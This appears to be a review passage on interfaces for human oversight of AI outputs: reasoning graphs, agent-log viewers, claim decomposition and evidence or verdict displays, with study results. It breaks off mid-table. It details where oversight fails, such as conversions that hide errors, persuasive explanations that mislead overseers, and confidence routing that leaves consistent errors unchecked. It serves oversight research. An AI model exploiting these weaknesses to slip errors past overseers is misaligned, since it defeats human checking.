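*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared editable plain text with Hippo, a system that turns a chain of thought into a tree of topics. Users can edit the tree, and Hippo pauses when their input could help. Sixteen people used Hippo for one ethical dilemma and plain text for another. One of the dilemmas was whether to take over the finances of parents in cognitive decline.

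| Average rating out of 7 | Text | Hippo | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Caution when reading the response | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

Participants felt more aware of the model's assumptions, but this may be partly because they had to pause and answer questions as they went along. The dilemmas had no right answers, so it is unknown whether participants' greater confidence was justified. Seven people became more cautious and seven became less cautious.

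Studies of this size can reveal where a display confuses people and whether they strongly prefer it. Pang and colleagues chose 16 participants to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered large. Measuring error rates takes many more judgments. If 8 of 16 people catch an error, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 72%. *TraceView* (2026) surveyed five researchers about a viewer for program-repair agents and describes its aim as design feedback, not statistical validation.

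### Logs of what an agent did

Graphs have helped people answer questions about the logs of AI agents, which record actions as well as reasoning. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, gave 20 people excerpts from ten coding sessions and asked one multiple-choice question about each. Participants saw half of the excerpts as the agent's ordinary text log and half as a graph of its actions. They answered 95% of questions correctly with the graph, in 44 seconds on average, compared with 76% in 100 seconds with the log.

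The graph showed failed actions in red, which probably made the questions about locating errors much easier. Real failures can take more interpretation. A user in a later case study found three red nodes in a run. The first was a web search that hit a usage limit, which did no harm because later searches worked. The other two occurred because the agent had no tool for writing files, so it never produced the web page the user wanted. Software can also only mark failures it detects, so an agent that runs every command successfully but does the wrong task produces no red nodes.

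Two smaller studies had similar results. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about agent runs faster with a new interface than with an existing dashboard, and got 93% right compared with 80%. In *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), five people did better with a graph than with a command-line viewer, but they all used the tools in the same order and the tasks may have favoured visual search.

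*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) comes closest to code review. It tests a tool that shows an agent's messages as two parallel conversations, with one-sentence summaries by a language model, and lists the agent's changes to the code in order. Twelve people took part, some using the tool and others the raw logs. Understanding of a run was almost the same (67% with the tool and 64% without), but people found 60% of bugs with the tool and 17% without. The bugs were in the program that runs the agent, not in the code that the agent wrote, so the study doesn't show how well reviewers would judge an agent's code. The tool also lets people pause a run and edit the agent's prompts, so the improvement can't be credited to its layout alone.

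All four experiments scored answers to questions about a run. None of them measured how often people accept bad runs or reject good ones.

### Errors introduced by the conversion

Yan and colleagues' software builds its graph from recorded actions. They chose this approach after interviewing 12 developers, who doubted agents' summaries of their own work. A chain of thought has no separate record of which steps depend on which, so a language model usually converts it into a graph, and the model can make mistakes.

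Suppose that the bathroom solution says "60 inches is 6 feet" and arrives at 60 square feet. The converting model could change what the overseer sees in three ways:

- **It repairs the error.** The graph shows 60 inches becoming 5 feet, and the overseer approves a step that the original model never wrote.
- **It hides the error.** The graph goes straight from "10 tiles" to "6 feet", without the step where the mistake happened.
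- **It adds an error.** The original text is right, but the graph multiplies the wrong two numbers, and the overseer rejects a sound solution.

Overseers miss errors that the display repairs or hides, and raise false alarms about errors it adds. Repairs seem the most worrying because the display looks better than the original reasoning, so the overseer has no reason to look further. If developers then train the model on the overseer's approval, they reward it for its mistake.

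There is little evidence about how often this happens. ReasonDiag's method for finding premises found about 90% of them in earlier tests, so perhaps one link in ten is missing. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a language model generated all 2,000 displays, including the plain-text ones, and the paper doesn't describe any check that the planted errors were still there. The model also worked from solutions in which a tag marked the step containing the error. It may have repaired some errors or made others more conspicuous, perhaps more often in some formats than in others.

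The safest approach is to stop the converting model from rewriting anything. Hippo's model inserts tags into the original text to mark topics and branches. A program could then remove the tags and confirm that the remaining text matches the original exactly. The model can still group passages badly, even if the wording is unchanged. Hippo also links the reasoning to the final response, but Pang and colleagues caution that these links reflect similar meaning and don't show what caused the response.

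Presenting reasoning as pseudo-code or a graph of calculations requires some rewriting, but software can check that the graph and the text contain the same numbers and operations. In the bathroom example, this check would flag that the text has 6 feet where the graph has 5. It would be less useful for reasoning in words, where dropping a single "not" can reverse the meaning.

Developers can measure how often conversion changes the errors in a solution by planting errors in some solutions, leaving others correct, and having the model convert them all without telling it which are which. People then compare the results with the originals and count the errors that the model repaired, hid or added. Even if all 100 planted errors survive, the true rate of loss could be as high as 3%. About 300 would have to survive, with none lost, to lower that limit to 1%. A second language model could do the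 comparison more cheaply, but it might miss the same things as the first.

During ordinary use, each node can link to the sentence it came from, as in ReasonDiag, so that the overseer can read the original before deciding. If the model leaves a step out of the graph, the overseer has no node to click, so the interface should also mark sentences in the original that the graph doesn't cover.

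## Splitting an answer into separate claims

An interface can also split an answer into a list of short statements for the overseer to judge separately, which researchers call *claim decomposition*. Most of the evidence comes from fact-checking by AI judges, and there is much less about people. Splitting tends to help weak AI judges check long texts and often hurts stronger ones.

### From a paragraph to a verdict

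Suppose a model writes this answer:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She and her husband discovered radium in 1898, and for this discovery she shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics. She was the greatest scientist of her time.

Checking it takes five steps:

1. **Split the text.** A language model usually does this. The last sentence is an opinion, so it drops out.
2. **Make each claim understandable alone.** "She" becomes "Marie Curie", and "this discovery" becomes "discovering radium".
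3. **Find evidence** for each claim, for example on Wikipedia.
4. **Judge** each claim against its evidence.
5. **Combine** the judgments into a verdict on the whole answer.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | True |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867. | True |
| Marie and Pierre Curie discovered radium in 1898. | True |
| Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics. | True |
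| Marie Curie received the 1903 prize for discovering radium. | False: it was for research on radiation |

(The discovery of radium earned Curie a second prize, in Chemistry, in 1911.)

The fifth claim is easy to omit because it only links two facts that already have their own rows. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) have their model list relationships such as cause, time and comparison before it writes claims, so that the claims preserve them.

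*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) defines an atomic claim as a minimal fact about a thing or about how things are related. Its annotators found 4,956 atomic claims in 500 Chinese answers, about ten per answer. People and models often split the same text differently. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators got different numbers of claims from 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT usually produced more.

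### How false alarms add up

The usual rule for combining judgments is that an answer is true only if every claim in it is true. This is logically correct, but it makes false alarms very common when the checker is imperfect.

Suppose an answer has 20 claims, one of them false. A checker catches a false claim 90% of the time and wrongly flags a true one 5% of the time. It passes each true claim with probability 0.95, so it passes all 19 with probability 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. It therefore flags at least one true claim about 62% of the time.

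If all 20 claims are true, the checker still rejects the answer 64% of the time. Here is the same checker measured on single claims and on whole answers:

| | One claim | Answer with 20 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Error detection rate | 90% | 96% (if one claim is false) |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 64% (if none is false) |
| d′ | 2.93 | 1.41 |
| c | 0.18 | −1.07 |

The checker judges individual claims well but whole answers poorly, and the combination rule has also made it much more likely to reject answers. Raising its threshold for each claim doesn't solve the problem. To reject only 5% of fully correct answers, it could flag only about 0.26% of true claims, and with the same d′ it would then catch about 55% of false ones.

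The individual flags are more useful than the verdict. For the answer with one false claim, the checker raises an average of 0.9 correct flags and 0.95 false ones, so about half of its flags are right. An overseer who rechecks the one or two flagged claims can dismiss most of the false flags with little work, although the checker still misses the false claim 10% of the time.

These figures assume that a mistake on one claim doesn't make a mistake on another more or less likely. Real mistakes probably cluster. For example, if a search returns a page about a different person with the same name, the checker may flag every claim about that person. When mistakes cluster, the same number of false flags falls on fewer answers. In the extreme case, where the checker flags either all 19 true claims or none, the 62% drops to 5%.

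There is some indirect evidence that failed claims cluster in the same sentences. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The grader marked 72% of claims correct, and sentences in the study contained about five claims each. If the failures were independent, about 20% of sentences would have none, but the grader marked 46% of sentences correct. Sentences with few claims could explain part of the gap, and the failures include real errors as well as false alarms.

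Some systems avoid the all-or-nothing rule by averaging the claims' scores. A common choice is the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to low scores. Suppose a checker scores 19 true claims at 0.95 each and one false claim at 0.10, and accepts any answer that scores above 0.5. The harmonic mean is 20 / (19/0.95 + 1/0.10) = 0.67, so the answer passes. If the answer had only three true claims and the false one, it would score 0.30 and fail. Averaging can therefore let a false claim through if the answer also contains enough true ones.

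The right rule for combining claim scores depends on what the overseer wants to know. Bouchard and colleagues found that a plain average tracked the share of correct claims better than the lowest score did. The average is useful for comparing models, but an overseer who must not let any false claim through needs a rule closer to taking the lowest score.

### When splitting helps an AI judge

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compared AI judges on whole texts and on the same texts after splitting. It used several published splitting methods, including FActScore, which tries to split text into the smallest possible facts, and VeriScore, which keeps only verifiable statements. The scores below are *balanced accuracy*, the average of the error detection rate and the share of correct texts accepted, so guessing scores 50%.

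| AI judge and text | Unsplit | VeriScore | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, single claims from Wikipedia | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| MiniCheck, single claims from Wikipedia | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| MiniCheck, ChatGPT answers | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ChatGPT answers | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

On the short Wikipedia claims, splitting lowered MiniCheck's score by 5 to 9 points, while the weaker AlignScore did 2 points better with FActScore splitting. On the longer ChatGPT answers, splitting with VeriScore improved both judges' scores slightly.

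Hu and colleagues describe a much larger gain for MiniCheck on the ChatGPT answers, based on its F1 score, which rose from 48 to about 68. (F1 combines what share of a category's cases a checker finds with how often it is right when it assigns that category.) But MiniCheck's balanced accuracy barely changed, so splitting probably moved its threshold more than it improved its ability to tell the categories apart.

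In a more controlled test, Hu and colleagues varied the length of the text and the number of claims separately. They built texts from one to nine statements taken from Bing Chat answers and had GPT-4o split each text into a set number of claims. For single statements, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For texts of nine statements, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

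They explain this as a trade-off. Short claims are easier to judge, but the splitting can go wrong, and so can the separate search for evidence on each claim. In their formula, splitting changes accuracy by

A(short) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

where A is the judge's accuracy on short claims or whole texts, E is the combined error from splitting and from all the searches, and e is the error from a single search. Suppose that E is 15% and e is 5%. A weak judge that is 60% accurate on whole texts and 75% on short claims gains about 7 points from splitting. A strong judge that goes from 85% to 90% loses about 4. Hu and colleagues didn't measure E and e, so the formula fits their results but can't yet predict new ones.

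They sort the splitting errors into four types, which could affect the Curie answer like this:

- **Omission:** the list leaves out the claim about why Curie won the prize.
- **Ambiguity:** a claim reads "She shared the prize", without naming the person or the prize.
- **Over-splitting:** the list includes "Marie Curie had a husband".
- **Altered meaning:** a claim says that Curie discovered radium alone.

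FActScore more often split answers too finely, while VeriScore more often left information out. When a language model looked for these errors and redid the split, FActScore's result with GPT-4o-mini on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly better than without splitting.

Splitting an answer can produce trivial claims. *Reasoning-CV* (Zheng and Lee, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o extracted "Cristiano Ronaldo has a team" from a claim that Ronaldo and his team lost all their international matches. Each trivial claim adds another chance for a false alarm under the strict rule, and raises the score of a bad answer under averaging.

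Zheng and Lee also found that MiniCheck scored lower after splitting, averaging 65.7 compared with 73.3 on whole claims. Its score fell by about 4 points on claims that linked two facts and 14 points on claims that linked four. So splitting may help with a long text made of separate facts but hurt with a short one whose facts depend on each other. For example, "The director of the film that won Best Picture in 1998 was born in Canada" is hard to split without leaving a claim about an unnamed director.

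Zheng and Lee instead train a model to reason about the whole claim. Their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 82.1, but it was trained on the same datasets, so that training may explain more of the gain than the lack of splitting does. They also note that GPT-4o checks the key facts one by one anyway when it reasons step by step.

*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the judge of that name, reports that splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4 but cost two to four times as much. All of these judges are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. If the pattern holds, current models gain little from splitting short texts, though it might still help them with very long ones.

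### Giving each claim its own evidence

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) argue that splitting works only if each claim comes with evidence about that claim. They split Twitter rumours into claims, then had annotators pick out the relevant sentences in news articles and label each claim.

A language model's F1 score for whole rumours rose from 0.56 to 0.63 with this evidence and the annotators' labels. When the researchers instead repeated all the evidence after every claim, the score reached only 0.59. On a different dataset, repeated evidence without labels lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.69.

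The 0.63 is optimistic because the model had labels showing which claims were true. Without them, it scored 0.55 even with the matched evidence, slightly worse than with no splitting. With labels from another run of the model, it scored about 0.60. Matching evidence to claims seems worthwhile, but it may not help a checker that is bad at judging the claims.

### Fitting the claims to the checker

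Different AI judges work best with claims of different sizes. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, found that a Llama model with retrieved evidence was most confident about claims containing one fact, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking was most confident about claims containing four.

DyDecomp is a small program trained to decide whether to split each claim further, with a reward when the judge became more confident. On claims from Perplexity's chatbot, accuracy rose by 12 points on average. On claims from ChatGPT, confidence rose without a matching gain in accuracy, and some results were much worse. For ChatGPT claims with four facts and retrieved evidence, the judge was right 65% of the time with DyDecomp and 81–89% with four fixed splitting methods, yet it was most confident with DyDecomp. A designer who chooses a layout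 because it makes overseers more confident could likewise make them less accurate.

Magomere and colleagues trained a splitter on a broader set of goals. An 8-billion-parameter model first learned from examples by a much larger one. Its rewards then depended on whether MiniCheck reached the right verdict and on whether another model found the claims clear, complete and checkable. The results are averages over six tests. DyDecomp kept its original judge, a Llama model, while the other splitters were paired with MiniCheck:

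| Splitter | Claims per text | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 22.9 | 64.3% | 65.5 |
| DyDecomp | 1.7 | 64.7% | 65.9 |
| VeriScore | 8.3 | 69.6% | 69.8 |
| Same 8B model, before training | 7.8 | 68.5% | 69.2 |
| 405B model with the same prompt | 8.7 | 70.5% | 71.1 |
| Trained 8B model | 8.1 | 71.4% | 71.8 |

After training, a small splitting model matched one about fifty times its size. The comparison did not include unsplit text, so it is less clear whether splitting with the trained model beats leaving the text whole. On the ChatGPT answers that Hu and colleagues also used, MiniCheck scored 56.4% with the trained splitter, compared with 56.8% on unsplit text in their similar setup.

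The averages also hide large differences in how readily each setup rejects answers. On long Bing Chat answers, MiniCheck with the trained splitter rejected 50% of bad answers and 39% of good ones. The Llama judge with DyDecomp rejected 8% and 6%. The setups used different judges as well as different splitters, so the difference may come partly from the judge. Both setups barely separated good answers from bad (d′ of about 0.3 and 0.1), yet DyDecomp has the higher F1 score on this test, 67.6 compared with 59.2. The paper describes its F1 scores as averages over both categories, but a judge that rejects only 8% of bad answers can't average more than about 56. Balanced accuracy is therefore the safer measure.

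### How often the splitting goes wrong

Recent models make few mistakes when they split simple factual text. Two of the researchers on the study by Bouchard and colleagues checked 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Faithful to the answer | 409 of 410 (99.8%) |
| Understandable alone | 397 of 410 (96.8%) |
| Claims missing from the lists | 3 |

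The 13 unclear claims are nearly one per answer, so an overseer would still need the original text. The answers were biographies and facts about subjects like mountains and chemical elements. Such answers probably contain fewer arguments and qualifications than legal advice, for example.

*VetScore* (2026) reports a similar check on answers to veterinary questions. Of 120 randomly chosen passages, 11 had a problem with the split, including five where the meaning had shifted slightly. The checkers found no invented or missing claims. Correcting the splits changed the scores of the affected passages by 0.07 on average.

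### People judging small units

People agree more when they rate small units. In *LongEval* (2023), annotators judged how faithful long summaries were to their sources. Switching to smaller units, such as clauses, cut the standard deviation between annotators' scores from 18.5 to 6.8.

Annotators can agree and still be wrong, though, because they can all miss the same error. Some of the improvement may also come from averaging many small judgments, which reduces the effect of careless mistakes on the score. Bouchard and colleagues found a similar pattern with AI judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed on 89–92% of claims but only 82–85% of sentences.

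*LongEval* also reports that judging half of the units ranked summaries in nearly the same order as judging all of them (a correlation of 0.89, where 1 means the same order). This saves effort when comparing models, but it is a bad way to oversee a single answer, because if one of its 20 claims is false, a random half will leave it out half the time.

Direct tests of error detection are harder to find. Hu and colleagues cite QABriefs, a 2020 system that split claims to produce briefings and made crowdworkers more accurate at fact-checking. Google DeepMind has tested an assistant that splits sentences into claims for human raters. Both systems also give people extra information, so neither test isolates the effect of listing claims separately. Akhter and colleagues leave open whether separate claims would help journalists find disputed points or just give them more to think about.

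Splitting an answer into claims could make overseers more or less accurate. A list reduces search, in Larkin and Simon's sense, and makes a false detail harder to skim past than it would be in a fluent paragraph. But checking 20 claims at 30 seconds each takes ten minutes, and the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues had three minutes for a whole answer. Human overseers' false alarms also add up across claims. An overseer who wrongly doubts one true claim in 20 and rejects any answer containing a claim they doubt will reject most long answers that are entirely correct.

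### What a list of claims conceals

An answer can mislead even if every claim in it is true. Suppose a model's summary of a drug trial correctly gives the number of patients, the length of the trial and the improvement in symptoms, but leaves out that a tenth of the patients had serious side effects. An overseer who checks each claim separately will find nothing false. To notice the omission, the overseer has to compare the answer with the source or ask what a good answer should contain.

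Splitting an answer into claims can also hide what the answer emphasizes. For example, an answer might spend four sentences on one study that found a large effect and half a sentence on nine that found none. The list would then contain several true claims about the one study and a single true claim about the other nine. Someone reading the original paragraph might notice the imbalance, but an overseer who judges one claim at a time has little reason to look for it.

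Splitting an answer can remove the links between its claims, but these are the easiest part to repair. For example, "sales rose after the price cut" and "sales rose because of the price cut" can both become "the price was cut" and "sales rose". If the splitter lists the causal claim as a separate item, any error in it stays visible. A premise tree does something similar for the steps of an argument.

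Removing doubtful claims can introduce omissions. Bouchard and colleagues tested a method that drops the claims a model is least sure of and has a language model rewrite the answer from the rest. Dropping half of the claims raised the share of correct ones in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies from 72% to about 90%. The researchers warn that the rewritten answers also sound more confident, which could make readers more likely to trust the remaining errors. Their software therefore reports the original answer and every claim's confidence score, including those of the claims it removed.

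## Evidence, explanations and verdicts shown beside an answer

Splitting an answer into claims shows an overseer what to check, but the overseer still has to find out whether each claim is true. An interface can help by showing aids beside the answer, such as the source document, a few quotations, a model's explanation or a second model's verdict. In the main experiments, explanations and verdicts made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Quotations improved accuracy less when the AI was right but did not measurably reduce it when the AI was wrong.

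### Nine versions of a fact-checking assistant

The most detailed comparison comes from Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built an AI fact-checker and tested which parts of its output help people. They paid members of the public to judge sentences from answers by Google's chatbot, which trained fact-checkers had already labelled as accurate or inaccurate. Everyone could search the web, and most people also saw some of the AI fact-checker's output. For a sentence about strawberries and vitamin C, the full output looks roughly like this:

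| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Search results | Links and snippets for "recommended daily value of vitamin c" |
| Evidence | Exact quotations from web pages, one giving 58.8 mg per 100 g of strawberries |
| Reasoning | Adults need 40 mg a day, so strawberries are a good source |
| Verdict | Accurate |
| Confidence | High (95%) |

The ten groups had about 72 people each. One group had no assistance. Each of the others saw search results alone, search results with evidence, one of six displays that varied the reasoning, verdict and confidence, or two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. People were warned that the assistant could be misleading.

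The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure. Its verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time, so people did better without it than it did alone. Here is how accurate people were with five of the ten displays, with the sentences also split by whether the AI's verdict was right:

| Display | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
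| Search results | 68.7% | no reliable change | no reliable change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Opposing arguments | 64.9% | no reliable change | no reliable change |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. One caption in the paper gives unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, but the two right-hand columns imply 67.4%, which fits the 67.3% given elsewhere.)

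Only the display of search results with evidence reliably made people more accurate overall than no assistance. Adding reasoning and a verdict to the same evidence made people about 7 points more accurate when the AI was right and about 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. The evidence was still on the screen, so a lack of evidence did not cause the drop in accuracy.

A verdict shown alone seemed to influence people less. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its verdict did somewhat worse than people without assistance, but the difference could be due to chance. The harm was statistically significant when a confidence score was added to the verdict (p = 0.042), and the evidence of harm was much stronger when reasoning was added (p < 0.001).

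The harm from reasoning with verdicts is better established than the benefit of evidence. The p-value for evidence is 0.023, uncorrected for the nine displays tested. If no display had any effect, nine independent tests would produce at least one p-value this low about 19% of the time. The harm appeared again in a separate group who could double their pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right.

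That bonus didn't make people more accurate overall, with or without assistance. Unassisted people were more accurate with the bonus on the sentences the AI had got wrong (67.1% compared with 61.4%), so they may have been trying harder. But people who saw the reasoning and verdict still agreed with the AI when it was wrong.

Every version of the assistant made people slower, and search results alone slowed them most. Evidence therefore adds time in this setting, where people without it could decide how much to look up.

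### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

The 280 sentences were part of a larger set of 1,918. On the whole set, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and unassisted individuals were right 75.1% of the time. Jain and colleagues looked for a way to combine the two that would be more accurate than the AI alone.

The AI fact-checker ran 50 times on each sentence. After badly formatted outputs were discarded, the AI's verdict was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of remaining runs that gave that verdict. When confidence was above 62%, the AI's verdict was accepted. Otherwise, people decided by majority vote.

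| Who decides | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with uncertain sentences sent to unassisted people | 89.3% |
| AI, with uncertain sentences sent to people with search results and evidence | 91.3% |

The last figure, about 91%, combines two groups of sentences. The AI was right on about 92.4% of the 1,638 sentences it kept. The majority vote of people shown evidence was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences sent to them.

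Most of the remaining errors, about 125, are in the AI's confident verdicts, which nobody checks, compared with about 43 in the sentences that people decide. If the AI fact-checker makes the same mistake in all 50 runs, its confidence is 100% and no person sees the sentence. So although routing by confidence is a good way to raise average accuracy, it is a poor safeguard against an AI that is consistently wrong about something. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so it might work less well on new ones.

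Routing affects which display is best, because it determines how often the AI is right on the sentences that people see. Suppose that the accuracy figures for right and wrong verdicts stayed the same on any set of sentences. Here is how accurate each approach would then be:

| | AI right 60% of the time | AI right 75% | AI right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with search results and evidence | 73% | 75% | 78% |
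| People who also see reasoning and verdict | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| AI alone | 60% | 75% | 90% |

On these assumptions, showing reasoning with a verdict is the best choice only when the AI is right between about 74% and 76% of the time. Evidence works better below that range, and the AI does better without the person above it. The real figures would shift somewhat, since people probably also find it easier to judge the sentences the AI is sure about. Still, when Jain and colleagues tried different displays at different levels of confidence, they gained nothing over using a single display.

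### When the raters get better

It is less clear how much of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% came from the evidence. Jain and colleagues opened that round to previous participants to get enough votes per sentence, and they acknowledge that practice may have helped.

A later round supports this suspicion. By then, many people in the pool had practised on this task or similar ones for other teams. Without assistance, participants got 74.1% of the uncertain sentences right, up from 67.3% in the earlier round. Search results with evidence no longer made a reliable difference. The full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

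That 70.0% is about what less practised people had achieved with nearly the same display. Perhaps weak raters had benefited from relying on the verdict, which later kept better raters from using what they had learned. Weaker raters may also have dropped out between rounds, which could account for some of the improvement.

Routing still worked with practised raters, and the combined system reached 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence. In this round the assisted and unassisted raters came from the same pool at the same time, so the 0.2-point difference is a fairer estimate of what evidence adds for practised raters than the earlier two-point difference. A developer who tests an assistant on new raters should therefore test it again once they have some experience.

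### The source, three passages or an explanation

Overseers often check an answer against a document they already have. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, tested this with 162 members of the public. Each participant judged 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on endangered animals. According to one article, giving predators other food had cut their attacks on the nests of capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%. One wrong answer was that the feeding had raised breeding success by 35%.

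On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. People could open one kind of help for each answer:

- **Source:** the whole article as a PDF, which they could search.
- **Passages:** the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the question and the answer.
- **Explanation:** a language model's account of why the answer was appropriate.

The paper reports accuracy and how often people accepted an answer. Together these determine the error detection rate H and the false alarm rate F. With 30% of answers wrong,

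accuracy = 0.7 × (1 − F) + 0.3 × H

acceptance = 0.7 × (1 − F) + 0.3 × (1 − H)

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 0.6 × H − 0.3, so

H = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6

For the explanation group, this is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 40%. The last four rows of this table are calculated in this way and are not figures from the paper:

| | Source | Passages | Explanation |
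|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (correct judgments) | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Error detection rate (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| False alarm rate (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| d′ (calculated) | 1.97 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| c (calculated) | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.15 |

Accuracy didn't differ reliably between the groups (p = 0.08), but people with explanations missed about 60% of the wrong answers. In the paper's own comparison of accuracy on wrong answers, the explanation group did much worse than the source group (by 1.18 standard deviations) and the passages group (by 1.78), which matches the order of the calculated rates.

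Explanations seem to have made people much more willing to accept answers without making them much worse at telling good ones from bad. In this calculation, discrimination (d′) was similar with all three kinds of help, but the threshold for rejecting an answer was far higher with explanations. The d′ for explanations is imprecise because so few people rejected a correct answer. If the true rate of these false alarms were 3%, d′ would be 1.64, and at 1% it would be 2.09.

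A company that looked only at accuracy could easily pick the wrong display. If 10% of answers were wrong and these rates stayed the same, people would be about 92% accurate with explanations, 89% with the source and 84% with passages. Explanations would look best, even though people shown them would miss most of the errors.

Passages also have a drawback: although they saved about 13 seconds per answer compared with the source and appear to have raised error detection, they appear to have raised false alarms too. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may reject an answer when the passages don't contain enough to confirm it. This would matter most for answers that combine information from across an article, such as a list of threats to an animal. For these, people with the source were reliably more accurate than people with explanations, and somewhat more accurate than people with passages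 (p = 0.08). For simple answers, such as where a study took place, the kind of help made no reliable difference to accuracy.

The comparison is a harsh test of explanations. The researchers told people that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had prompted that AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes said the answer was wrong anyway. People in this group also couldn't open the article. A model that had honestly tried to check the answers would probably have misled people less often. But overseers often read explanations that a model wrote to defend its own answer, and the experiment is a reasonable guide to that situation.

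People didn't notice the problem. They were about equally confident in their judgments with all three kinds of help. Those shown explanations trusted them no more than others trusted the passages or the article, but they trusted the AI that had written the answers more (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among people shown the article and 4.3 among those shown passages).

### An earlier result with harder claims

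Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had found the same pattern three years earlier in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They used claims from a game in which players write true or false statements meant to fool other players. Eighty people, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, which was given ten passages from Wikipedia and was right about 78% of the claims.

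| Display | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | not given |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 min |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 min |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 min |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | not given |

Overall, people were 73% accurate with passages and 74% with explanations, compared with 59% with the claim alone. They took less than half as long with explanations as with passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than chance.

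When the AI was wrong, people who saw both the passages and the explanation were less accurate than people who saw only the passages (43% compared with 54%). They spent as long on the task, and most said they had based their decisions on the passages. With 16 people per group and about four wrong explanations per person, the 11-point gap could be chance, but it fits the much larger DeepMind experiment, in which a verdict misled people who could see the evidence.

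Si and colleagues also asked people how they had decided. Among those who saw only an explanation and correctly rejected it, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim false and then gave facts that supported the claim. People can only catch errors this way when the model contradicts itself, which newer models probably do less often.

Passages help only if they contain the right information. About 82% of the time, the ten passages included everything needed to check a claim. When something was missing, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 80% to 68%, and people's accuracy fell too. An interface that shows evidence should therefore make it easy to look beyond the passages the system chose.

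### Arguments for both sides

A display can also present the case for each possible answer and leave the choice to the overseer. This is a simple form of *debate*, a proposed oversight method in which AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges them. It also resembles evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against each hypothesis.

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, showing people arguments for both sides of a claim reduced over-reliance. When the ordinary single explanation was wrong, people were 56% accurate with both sides and 35% accurate with the single explanation. But when it was right, they were 73% accurate with both sides and 87% accurate with the single explanation. Across all claims, accuracy with both sides works out to about 69%, which is better than with no help but no better than with passages.

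A model can argue persuasively for a false claim. Some people believed that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins, even though the supporting argument only repeated the claim and the refuting argument gave his correct rank, fifth. In about 42% of their stated reasons, people compared how convincing the two sides were. In another 27%, they relied on both sides reaching the same conclusion, which happened because GPT-3.5 sometimes couldn't, or didn't, argue for its assigned side. A model that argues well for either side would remove that clue.

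Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether reading a language model's arguments for both possible answers to a question makes people less inclined to defer to the model. They gave 192 people four difficult two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People answered each question, chatted with the model, and answered again. Half of them read the arguments before the chat. Everyone knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on three of each person's four questions.

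| | Final accuracy |
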